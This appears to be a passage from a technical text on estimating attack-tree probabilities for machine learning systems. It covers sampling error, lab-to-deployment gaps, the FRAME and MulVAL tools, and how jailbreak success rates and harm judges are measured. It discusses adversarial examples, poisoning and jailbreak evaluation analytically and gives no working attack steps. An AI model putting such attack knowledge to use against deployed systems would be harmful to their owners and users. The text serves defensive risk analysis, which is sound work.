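The simple ratings differ between branches with the same CVSS score, and they rank intercepting the connection above two branches that CVSS ranks higher. The likelihood ratings are low for orchestration errors and model tampering because an attacker would usually need inside access or detailed knowledge of the system. The CVSS scores for those branches come from flaws in other software that an outsider could exploit over a network. Neither study tested attacks on a working assistant, so it is unclear which ranking is more accurate.

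## Where leaf values come from and how uncertain they are

Both studies of the hospital assistant take their leaf values from expert judgement, expressed as likelihood ratings or CVSS scores. An analyst can also use experiments or records of past incidents. Most trees for machine learning systems need all three sources.

### Experiments, incident records and judgement

| Leaf | Most useful source | What it usually leaves out |
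|---|---|---|
| An altered image fools the model | Experiment | Whether the rate holds for the deployed system |
| A copy reaches 90% agreement | Experiment | Whether the target resembles the one in the test |
| Poisoned samples pass a filter | Experiment on a public pipeline | Which pipeline the developer uses |
| Someone breaks into the server | Incident records | How many attempts failed |
| An employee accepts a bribe | Expert judgement | Any way to check the number |

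Experiments leave out how an attacker gets into a position to try the attack. Incident records could in principle cover this, but estimating a success probability requires a count of attempts as well as successes, and failed attacks are rarely discovered. If a database lists 12 successful attacks on spam filters, the success rate could be 12% (100 attempts) or 0.0012% (a million attempts).

The records are also limited. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, report that the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, including accidents such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Contributors often leave blank the optional fields that would help an analyst most, such as the attacker's intent and how the system failed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases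 depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large English-speaking companies. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats their counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

Surveys can capture some incidents that the media miss. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that evasion and data poisoning happen in practice, though less often than ordinary security incidents. The survey helps estimate how often attackers choose a method, but not how often the method works.

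MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its *Updates* (2025) introduced three labels for the evidence behind each technique: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These labels can help an analyst decide which leaves to include, but they are not probabilities. A "realized" attack may have worked once in a million attempts, far less often than a "feasible" one that works on 95% of inputs.

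Experts have to estimate the remaining leaf values. Dang and colleagues note that statistics on attackers' capabilities are hard to get and soon go out of date because the field changes so fast. An expert should therefore give a range, such as 0.2 to 0.6, and specify the event it refers to.

### Sampling error and zero counts

Even a measured rate is only an estimate. SimBA's error rate of 62% in the clothing experiment by Yamaguchi and Aoki corresponds to 31 of 50 images. Another 50 images would probably have given a different number. If an attack succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials, the Wilson interval for its true rate is

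$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 31 successes in 50 trials, it runs from 0.48 to 0.74.

Many researchers use a simpler interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It gives nearly the same answer here, but its width is zero when no attempt succeeds, so 50 failures would give an estimated success rate of zero with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested the simpler interval on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). With 100 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

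If an attack works on 6% of images, it still has about a 5% chance of failing on all 50 in a test, because $0.94^{50} \approx 0.045$. So zero successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. (The Wilson interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, ends at 7%.) In general, the highest rate $p$ that remains plausible after $n$ failures satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible rate |
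|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

An analyst who enters zero at a leaf removes every attack that needs that step. The zeros that Yamaguchi and Aoki measured after adversarial training came from tests with 50 images, so those attack methods could still have true success rates of several percent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how much an evaluator should learn from a test in which no attack succeeds. If the evaluator is unsure whether 1% or 0.5% of prompts produce harmful answers, 520 prompts without a harmful answer shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

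A few attempts by skilled testers can be more informative. Suppose the testers break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. A single failure to break a system then multiplies the odds that it is strong by nine. If they instead broke 85% of strong systems, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Kaur objects to judging a test by its attack success rate alone because the rate does not measure how well the test separates weak systems from strong ones.

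All these figures assume independent trials. If 50 video frames come from ten drives, and the five frames from each drive always give the same result, the test contains only ten independent trials. Ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

Picking the best attack introduces another error. Suppose five methods each have a true success rate of 0.5, and researchers test each on its own set of 50 images. The highest of the five measured rates will average about 0.58, because the top-scoring method usually had good luck. A tree that takes the maximum over methods is therefore likely to overstate the leaf's value. Testing the top-scoring method again on new images corrects this.

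### From the laboratory to a deployed system

A confidence interval covers only trials like those in the test. Wang and colleagues first reproduced the road-sign attacks in the laboratory, with success rates close to or higher than the published ones, yet the attacks seldom worked on commercial cars. Faulty copies therefore do not explain the failures. Laboratory rates can also be too low. One attack that always worked on a commercial car had a transfer success rate below 20% in its original paper.

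Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in the cars' software. Once a commercial system detects a sign, it remembers the sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, which is an AND node. An attacker who wants the car to detect a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once, which is an OR node. Suppose there are 20 such moments, all independent. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{20} = 0.12$, while one that makes a false sign appear only 10% of the time succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88$. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

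Differences in the number of attempts can be just as misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which one jailbreak method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The researchers based the higher score on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the lower score on a single response. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak and sent each unaltered request to a Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

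The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also makes mistakes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes but also counts a share $f$ of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The rates differ because the judge has different values of $t$, the share of successful attacks it marks as successes, and $f$, the share of failed attacks it marks as successes. One system has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$, and the other has $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$. The distortion is proportionally larger when attacks rarely succeed. With a true rate of 1%, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the measured rate is 5.9%, and most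 of the recorded successes are false. An analyst who knows $t$ and $f$ from a hand-checked sample can recover the true rate as $(\text{measured rate} - f)/(t - f)$.

The test requests are another source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found some that a model would not need to refuse, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy it was supposed to test. A high attack success rate on such requests does not show that the model is dangerous.

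The attacker's position may also differ. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the usual research assumptions about model stealing and privacy attacks do not represent how companies use AI. Experimenters also limit how much an attack may change an input. A spammer can rewrite a whole email and so may have more freedom than the experiment allowed, while someone putting stickers on a road sign has to avoid attention. Finally, the model may have changed since the test. In OpenAI's reasoning-extraction tests, a newer version resisted nearly all attempts.

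More laboratory trials cannot correct any of these differences, but a few trials on the deployed system can reveal them. If an attack succeeds in 62% of laboratory trials but fails in ten independent tries on the deployed system, the laboratory rate almost certainly does not apply there. At that rate, ten failures in a row would happen only about once in 16,000 times.

### FRAME

FRAME, by Shapira and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to turn published success rates into values for a particular system. It produces a ranked list of attacks instead of a tree, but it could supply leaf values.

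The owner first chooses one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about the system, how easily that attacker could interfere with it, and how much each kind of harm would matter. A language model rewrites the questions to fit the system, so the owner does not need to know about adversarial machine learning. FRAME then looks up which conditions each attack needs and multiplies the owner's scores for them. If an essential condition is missing, the attack's risk is zero. For example, an attack that relies on confidence scores is impossible if the system returns only decisions.

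The success rates come from a dataset of attacks in leading journals and conferences since 2010. GPT-4o extracted each attack's target, access, setting and success rate from the papers. FRAME uses exact matches for the owner's system if there are any. Otherwise it relaxes the matching criteria in steps and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i B_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $B_i$ is the average rate among the records at step $i$, and closer matches get a larger weight $w_i$. With invented weights of 3 and 1, rates of 0.8 in similar systems and 0.4 in less similar ones would give a combined rate of 0.7. FRAME then combines this rate with feasibility and impact, as described earlier, into a score of up to 10.

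The average has no error bars, although the records behind it may differ in all the ways described above. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so owners of less studied systems will often have to use records that match only loosely. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work, which probably raises the rates. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 extracted records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8, so some of the inputs to the calculation are wrong.

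FRAME was evaluated on six working systems, including an email malware classifier and a satellite communication system. For an online shop's model that ranks product reviews, FRAME gave two evasion attacks the highest scores, 5.98 and 5.59, followed by two attacks that slow the system down and one that copies the model. The developers agreed with this ranking. Three experts gave FRAME 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy across the six systems.

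The scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The experts saw FRAME's output before rating it and reached their ratings together, so the ranking could have influenced them. It would have been a better test to have them rank the attacks before seeing the output, or to try the attacks on the systems. The experts found one important omission: the questionnaire has no question about whether monitoring would detect an attack that needs many queries.

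Shapira and colleagues also show how FRAME could account for adversarial training, but their calculation counts the success rate twice. They multiply the old risk score by the attack's success rate after training, although the old score already includes the success rate before training. With a rate of 0.3 after training, the review-ranking model's top score falls from 5.98 to 1.79. If the rate before training was 0.6, the score should fall only by half, to 2.99. If it was already 0.3, training had no effect and the score should not change.

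### Trees with missing values

Sometimes the analyst knows how often a whole attack occurs but not how often its steps succeed. Buldas and colleagues observe that companies may have statistics on card skimming at cash machines but none on a particular skimming technique. The ordinary bottom-up calculation needs a value for every leaf and cannot use known values for higher nodes.

One method turns the tree into a set of equations and inequalities. Hard constraints come from the AND and OR rules, and every solution must satisfy them. Soft constraints, such as "card skimming is at least as likely as physically taking a card", come from data and expert opinion, and the method may relax them if they conflict.

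Suppose records show that 6% of attempts to get past a classifier succeed, and that success requires both an account and an altered image that works. If the image works with probability 0.62, the probability of getting an account is $0.06/0.62 \approx 0.10$. Using the interval of 0.48 to 0.74 for the image gives a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for the account. The calculation is valid only if the 6% and the 62% refer to the same kind of attacker and system.

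Larger trees usually have many solutions. Buldas and colleagues demonstrate the method on cash machine fraud, with illustrative figures for Lisbon. Their data conflict, because one constraint makes trapping cards and trapping cash equally likely, while the historical values are 0.0094 for cards and 0.0150 for cash. One program resolves this by dropping the value for cash. Another changes the values to 0.0113 and 0.0131. For stealing a card, which has no data, the solutions range from 0.006 to 0.5, so a program can assign a value to every leaf even when the data barely constrain some of them.

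The example also contains a numerical error. The text reports 83 attacks on 300 machines in six years, or $83/1{,}800 = 0.0461$ per machine per year, but the table and the solutions use 0.0046. The larger figure must be correct, since the table's rates for the four types of fraud add up to 0.0454.

Correcting it would not fix the tree, because the tree multiplies the rate for each attack type by the probability of getting access to the machine. Those rates describe completed attacks, so every skimming attack in the records had already gained access. In one solution, access has a probability of 0.0068 and skimming 0.0172. Multiplying them gives a yearly rate of about 0.0001, less than a hundredth of the rate in the data, even before accounting for the criminal's need for a PIN.

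### Carrying uncertainty to the root

Once every leaf has a range, the analyst can calculate a range for the root. The following invented tree has one value from an expert and two from tests with 50 images:

- Get an altered image past the classifier (OR)
  - Use queries to the live classifier (AND)
    - Get an account that allows enough queries (expert's range 0.2 to 0.6)
    - Find an altered image that works (31 of 50)
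  - Use an image prepared on a surrogate (0 of 50)

With the middle of the expert's range and the measured rates, the root probability is $0.4 \times 0.62 \approx 0.25$, and the surrogate branch contributes nothing to it.

The simplest way to include the uncertainty is to calculate the tree once with every leaf at its lowest value and once with every leaf at its highest. This works because a higher value at a leaf never lowers the root here. With the Wilson intervals, the results are

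$$0.2 \times 0.48 = 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - (1 - 0.6 \times 0.74)(1 - 0.07) = 0.48$$

The range from 0.10 to 0.48 is cautious, since all three leaves are unlikely to be at the same extreme together.

A simulation takes this into account by drawing a value for each leaf, calculating the root and repeating both steps thousands of times. For a measured leaf with $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the draws can come from the Bayesian distribution that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, $\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+n-s)$, which assumes that all rates are equally likely before the trials. For the expert's range, the draws can treat every value between 0.2 and 0.6 as equally likely. One draw might be 0.35 for the account, 0.66 for the altered image and 0.01 for the surrogate, which gives 0.24 at the root.

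| Method | Central value | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single values | 0.25 | None |
| Lowest and highest values | None | 0.10 to 0.48 |
| Simulation (middle 95% of results) | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

The simulation gives a narrower range because it assumes that the errors at the leaves are unrelated. If the same faulty judge scored both image tests, both rates could be too high together, so the simulation should draw the judge's error once and apply it to both leaves. A shared step also needs a single draw for the whole tree. The simulation also assumes that the expert's range contains the true value, although experts are often overconfident.

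### Choosing which leaf to measure next

Sensitivity analysis shows which leaf contributes most to the uncertainty at the root. The analyst moves one leaf across its range while keeping the others at central values, here 0.4, 0.62 and 0.02:

| Leaf | Its range | Resulting range at the root | Width |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Get an account | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.14 to 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Find an altered image that works | 0.48 to 0.74 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.10 |
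| Use an image prepared on a surrogate | 0 to 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.05 |

The owner should look into account access first. If a test of the sign-up process narrowed that leaf to between 0.35 and 0.45, the cautious range at the root would shrink from 0.10–0.48 to 0.17–0.38. Testing ten times as many altered images on the live classifier, which researchers may prefer because it is easier, would only shrink the range to 0.12–0.44 if the success rate stayed the same.

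The widest range does not always matter most to a decision. An owner who only wants to know which route is easier for the attacker can already tell from the tree, because the query route has a probability of at least 0.10 and the surrogate route has a probability of at most 0.07.

The priorities change after the owner adds a defence. If the owner makes the query route impossible by closing public access to the classifier, the surrogate leaf alone determines the root value. That value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.07, and an analyst who had entered zero for the leaf would report that the system was safe. Testing more surrogate images is then the most useful next step. If none of 299 independent trials succeeds, the owner can rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, at least for attacks like those tested.

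## Objections to attack trees and the models proposed instead

One of the main objections to attack trees is that they can miss attacks. Better measurements improve the values on a tree's leaves, but they cannot reveal a branch that the analyst left out. Critics also object that trees handle loops and changing conditions badly, grow too large, and depend too much on the details of one system.

### Attacks nobody thought of

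An attack tree contains only the attacks that its author thought of. Suppose the tree for the malicious file leaves out an employee who would mark the file as harmless for a bribe of 300. The tree gives a minimum cost of 800, but the true minimum is 300. Under the usual rules, adding a missing attack never raises the minimum cost or lowers the probability that at least one route works. The 800 is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, so a tree can show that a system is easy to attack but not that it is hard to attack.

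Other ways of listing threats have the same weakness. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reviews earlier studies of STRIDE and of LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats. Participants in those studies identified threats that were largely correct, but missed many others.

Analysts can look for missing branches by going through an existing list of threats and recording why each one is in the tree or does not apply. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) collects 93 threats to machine learning systems, 26 of them from real incidents in MITRE ATLAS. Programs can also draft trees. *SynAT* (2026) describes one that builds them from online discussions. Security analysts accepted 102 of its 121 trees for Huawei's security knowledge base. They rejected 13 because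 the knowledge base already covered the attack, and six because they were hard to understand.

None of these methods finds an attack that nobody has described yet. An analyst who drew a tree for an image classifier in 2010 would probably have left out adversarial examples, because researchers had studied them mainly in spam filters. Analysts can partly remedy this by adding a leaf for "an attack not in this tree". They have to guess its probability, but omitting the leaf amounts to guessing zero. If the listed attacks succeed with probability 0.25 and the analyst gives the extra leaf 0.1, the probability at the root rises to $1 - 0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.325$.

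### Loops and changing state

The branches of a tree never lead back to an earlier node, but an attacker often has to repeat earlier steps. In the malicious-file example, the attacker copies the model (cost 2,000, success probability 0.6) and then prepares a file on the copy (cost 500, success probability 0.7). Retrying each step until it works costs about 4,048 on average. Suppose the owner retrains the model with probability $r$ after each failed file. Retraining makes the copy useless, so the attacker then has to copy the new model.

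Let $N$ be the expected remaining cost without a good copy, and $C$ the expected remaining cost with one. Then

$$N = \frac{2{,}000}{0.6} + C, \qquad C = 500 + 0.3\,\big(r N + (1-r)\,C\big)$$

With $r = 0$, $N$ is 4,048 as before. It rises to about 4,762 with $r = 0.5$, and to about 5,476 if the owner retrains after every failure ($r = 1$). The calculation is short, but it needs a diagram with an arrow from "good copy" back to "no copy", which a tree does not allow.

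Many attacks do not need an arrow back to an earlier position. If the attacker never loses anything already gained, going back only adds effort, so the easiest attack contains no loop. Where a loop matters, the analyst can calculate that part separately and put the result on a leaf, such as 4,762 for "get a file past the model using a copy". Modelling the whole system as changing states quickly becomes impractical. Twenty true-or-false facts give more than a million possible states, whereas a tree can have one leaf for each fact.

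### Size

Computers can handle trees with hundreds of nodes, so size is mainly a problem for the people who read them and supply the values. The road-sign tree of Yamaguchi and Aoki had 68 nodes for a single classifier. A company with 40 such classifiers would have 2,720 nodes to maintain.

Much of that work is repetitive. Schneier advised organisations to build libraries of reusable trees, and a subtree for "get an account" or "break into a server" could serve all 40 classifiers with different values. Success rates are harder to reuse, since an attack that works on one classifier may fail on another.

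Analysts can also break an attack into less detailed steps. A leaf labelled "break into the server" covers dozens of possible methods, but it is good enough if the owner has a reasonable combined estimate for them. One recent project applied this idea to entire attacks and therefore rejected attack trees.

### A sequence of tactics instead of a tree

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much more harm criminals and governments can do when they use AI in cyberattacks. AI is the attacker's tool here, and the targets are ordinary computer networks. There are nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. In each one,

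$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{probability of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

An attack tree could supply at most the third factor. Murray and colleagues considered using one and gave three reasons against it:

- A tree describes one particular network. If the analyst treats that network as typical, the tree misses how differently AI may help against other networks.
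- There is little data about particular network setups.
- Experts might have to supply an impossible number of values. Estimating how so many steps depend on each other would also risk overfitting, which means adjusting a model to accidents in its data.

They conclude that attack trees capture the wrong level of abstraction for their work. In place of a tree, they use the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do in computer networks. The tactics include getting initial access, moving from one machine to another, and taking data out. A tactic belongs in a scenario only if failing at it would defeat the attack, so the attacker has to succeed at every tactic on the list:

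$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ means that the attacker succeeds at tactic $i$. Some scenarios divide a tactic into techniques and combine these by AND, OR or CHOICE. CHOICE means that any of the techniques would be enough, but the attacker can try only one.

This structure is itself a shallow attack tree, with an AND node at the top and at most 14 children. So although Murray and colleagues argue against drawing a detailed tree for one network when the question is about thousands of networks, they have not shown that AND and OR nodes are the wrong tools.

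To simplify the experts' task, they ask for the probability of success at each tactic given success at only the previous one. This is correct if nobody can reach a tactic without succeeding at all the earlier ones. But their list of tactics need not follow the order of the attack, and when it doesn't, the shortcut can be wrong. If the earlier example with equal numbers of experts and novices had three steps instead of two, the true chance of completing all three would be 0.37, and the shortcut would give 0.34. This error is small, and much smaller than the error from assuming independence, which would give 0.125.

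### How the experts supply the probabilities

Murray and colleagues estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task. The tasks come from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which has ten factors. Each expert made estimates for five benchmark tasks per factor, 50 in all. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their differences at an online workshop and estimated everything again.

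Even this simple model required up to $50 \times 9 \times 2 = 900$ best guesses. The third objection to trees is therefore practical, because they can require even more. A tree with 22 leaves, like the one for the panda reserve, would require 110 estimates per expert in each round instead of 50, not counting estimates of how the leaves depend on each other.

For the other eight scenarios, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the total increase in harm could be less than a tenth of theirs.

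A simulation combines the experts' estimates. Each run uses one expert's answers for all factors, so the simulation preserves any tendency of an expert to be pessimistic about several factors at once. In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

They also list many simplifications:

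- Each tactic either succeeds or fails, so a partly successful step cannot make a later one harder.
- An attacker may use the same tactic several times in one attack, but the experts give a single probability for all of these together.
- There is only one path through each attack.
- Defenders do not respond to the attackers' use of AI, and attackers get around all of the AI system's safeguards.
- The data on past attacks are sparse, especially for failed ones.
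- Completely new kinds of attack are outside the model.

A model that replaces the tree with a sequence of tactics represents an attack that only sometimes works by giving each tactic a probability, with a range for the expert's uncertainty. An attack tree can do the same. The sequence does not help with outcomes that come in degrees or solve the problem of unknown attacks.

### Whether the argument applies to attacks on machine learning

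The force of the first reason depends on who uses the tree. A regulator or insurer who wants to know the risk to all road-sign classifiers has the same problem as Murray and colleagues. The tests by Wang and colleagues showed that commercial cars differ widely, so a tree for one "typical" car would be misleading. The maker of a particular car, however, needs to know the details of that car, so a tree's dependence on them is an advantage.

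The lack of data is a smaller problem for some steps in attacks on machine learning. For example, a classifier's owner can test a thousand altered images on it in an afternoon to measure how often they succeed. Measuring the success rate of network intrusions the same way would require breaking into a thousand company networks, which nobody can do. Data are still scarce for conventional steps, such as bribing an employee, and for the later training of a poisoned model.

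Experiments also leave fewer questions for experts. In the invented tree with a classifier and a surrogate, only one of the three leaves needed an expert's estimate. Murray and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when the estimates cover whole populations of systems and weakest when an owner can test the system directly. An analyst can also combine the two approaches, using a short sequence of tactics to describe how an attacker reaches the model and a detailed tree to describe the attack on the model itself.

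### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows how conditions in a computer network let an attacker gain one kind of access after another. An analyst usually builds an attack tree from the goal down, whereas a program can build an attack graph starting from a list of machines, connections and known flaws.

*Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) counts 70 types of diagram. Of these, 42 show sequences and 28, including attack trees, show what causes or enables what.

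MulVAL is an open-source program that generates attack graphs by applying general rules to information from network scanners and public databases of flaws. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program on it accepts network connections, the program has a flaw that gives remote attackers control, and the attacker can connect to it. The result is a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule.

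A rule works like an AND node because all its conditions have to hold. A fact that several rules can produce works like an OR node. Unlike in a simple tree, each fact appears only once, however many attacks use it.

Generating graphs with MulVAL addresses some of the objections to attack trees. When the owner adds a machine or closes a connection, the program can build a new graph, so nobody has to redraw it by hand. Its running time also grows only polynomially with the size of the network, whereas some older tools took exponential time. But the graph is only as complete as the rules and the list of flaws, so it will omit model poisoning if nobody has written a rule for it.

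### Adding machine learning to MulVAL

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) adds rules for machine learning systems to MulVAL. The original MulVAL treats a model's training data like any other file, so it cannot infer that someone who changes the file can also change the model's decisions.

They began with the systems that Uber and Google use to run machine learning and identified 15 assets, including the store of raw data, the labelling process, the trained model and the service that answers queries. They then reviewed 21 attack techniques and described what the attacker needs for each. Their rule for one kind of black-box evasion has five conditions, including query access and general knowledge of the task. A rule for poisoning through a surrogate has ten conditions, including that the attacker can change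 the training data and labels and that the owner keeps retraining the model. The retraining condition corresponds to one of the steps in the ordered poisoning tree that the attacker does not control.

To rate the severity of the attacks, eight experts compared pairs of attributes, for example by deciding which of two kinds of access is harder to get. Their answers agreed well, with a score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black-box evasion and model extraction through queries ranked as the most severe because they require little from the attacker. Poisoning scored lower because the attacker has to write to the training data. The lower score is reasonable for a company that trains on its own records, but less so for a developer who collects text and images from the public web.

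Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the method on an invented company network. The attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer and has two routes:

| Route | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Query the model and alter the input | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Break into the web server, then the database, and poison the training data | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The second route shows the main benefit of the extension. A machine learning specialist might have ignored the ordinary flaws in the web server and the database, and a network engineer might have found them without realising that they lead to the model.

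The likelihoods are much less convincing. For attacks on the model, the paper allows only three values, 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71, depending on whether the attack's performance is high, medium or low. The values come from an older version of CVSS, where they describe how complicated it is to exploit a software flaw. The likelihood therefore can't fall below 0.35 for an attack that works on 5% of inputs, or rise above 0.71 for one that works on 95%. If altered inputs fooled the model only 5% of the time, the first route's risk would be about 0.02 instead of 0.20, and the owner should deal with the second route first.

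The paper's formula also contradicts its example. The formula assigns 0.71 to low performance, but the example uses 0.35. The example makes more sense, because an attack that performs badly should be less likely to succeed. With the formula as printed, both routes would have a risk of 0.20, which would not support the paper's conclusion that the owner should start with the first.

The extension does not fully solve the problem of loops either. In Bitton and colleagues' description, the program calculates a node's likelihood only after processing every node that leads to it. Each node in a loop leads back to itself, so the program cannot calculate its likelihood until someone cuts the loop.

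An analyst could keep the graph and replace the three fixed values with measured success rates. The analyst would then use the rules to find routes to the model, and experiments to estimate the probability that the final attack works.

### New causal relations

Researchers working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argue that machine learning needs more than additional rules. In *Attacks on ML Systems* (2022), which sets out a research direction, Zou, Zhang and colleagues write that methods developed for company software and networks no longer suit machine learning systems very well. One of them, Anoop Singhal, returned to the subject in *Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2025). According to NIST's summary, the paper presents a new way to model the relations that machine learning introduces, which existing frameworks for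 tracing causes do not handle well enough.

In an attack graph of an ordinary network, one step usually gives the attacker a privilege that the next step requires, such as control of a machine. Data poisoning and adversarial examples produce wrong answers instead, and the attacker may never gain control of anything. The effect of poisoning also passes through training, a different kind of link from a network connection.

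The rules of Bitton and colleagues already represent part of this, since they connect a model to its training data. But a rule that "poisoned data corrupts the model" does not specify how much poisoned data is needed, so an arrow for this relation needs a success rate that depends on the number of poisoned samples. Without that rate, the more detailed causal model would show that an attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

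### Whether people can use the trees

Even a sound method can fail if people misread its diagrams. Schiele and Gadyatskaya tested this with 102 undergraduates at Leiden University. Of these, 53 studied computer science and had an average of three years of programming experience. The other 49 mostly studied law, governance or policy and had an average of about two and a half months of programming experience. Both groups attended the same 90-minute lecture.

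The students could then take a quiz on existing attack-defense trees and do a homework assignment in which they drew three trees of their own. The average shares of correct answers in the quiz were:

| Concept | Law and policy students | Computer science students |
|---|---:|---:|
| Root nodes | 91% | 89% |
| Leaf nodes | 40% | 70% |
| Defence nodes | 51% | 61% |
| Attack vectors | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

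The difference between the groups was statistically significant only for leaf nodes. Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that the trees are highly effective for both groups and that technical background makes little difference. That conclusion is too generous given the quiz results, because analysts enter the values at the leaves, and students without a technical background identified leaves correctly less than half the time.

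The students did better at drawing trees. In one task, they turned a written description of an attack into a tree, and 57 of the 89 trees had the same number of levels, and of each kind of node, as the original. In another, they chose their own scenario, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the trees as largely complete. They found no sign that the computer science students did better than the others on this task. The researchers counted a step with two parents as a mistake, although such shared steps are useful in trees for machine learning.

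Both groups considered the trees useful, more for communicating about attacks than for analysing them. The results also support the objection about size. The quiz used four trees of increasing complexity, and the share of students who found them easy to understand fell from 90% for the first to 45% for the last.

Other studies broadly agree that people with technical training can use the method. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) found a good level of understanding among 25 participants, and a later experiment with 49 computer engineering students gave similar results. Two earlier studies found that attack trees helped people analyse threats better than misuse cases did. Misuse cases describe how someone might abuse a system.

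In an experiment by Lallie and colleagues, by contrast, people with a computer science background did much better than others with both fault trees and attack graphs. Schiele and Gadyatskaya suggest that the labels explain the difference, because some of those trees contained terms that only a specialist would know, whereas their own study deliberately used trees without jargon. Trees for machine learning can easily have the same problem, since a manager may understand "put stickers on the sign" but not "iterative white-box perturbation".

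### Acceptance and correct prediction

These studies measure whether people understand, like and can draw the trees, but not whether the trees predict attacks. A team could find its tree clear and useful even if the tree left out an attack that later succeeded. The good ratings experts gave FRAME, the tool by Shapira and colleagues, are also evidence of acceptance.

No published study appears to have compared attack trees drawn for a machine learning system with later attacks. The studies of STRIDE and LINDDUN come closer to such a test because they count the threats that participants missed, but they rely on a list of threats rather than a record of what attackers did.

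Such a study would be feasible. Several teams could draw trees for the same system and submit them before independent testers attacked it. Researchers could then count how many of the successful attacks each tree included and compare its probabilities with how often the attacks succeeded. If the testers tried 40 different attacks that a tree had each given a probability of 0.2, about eight should succeed. If 25 succeeded, those probabilities would be far too low, even if the participants had found the diagram clear.
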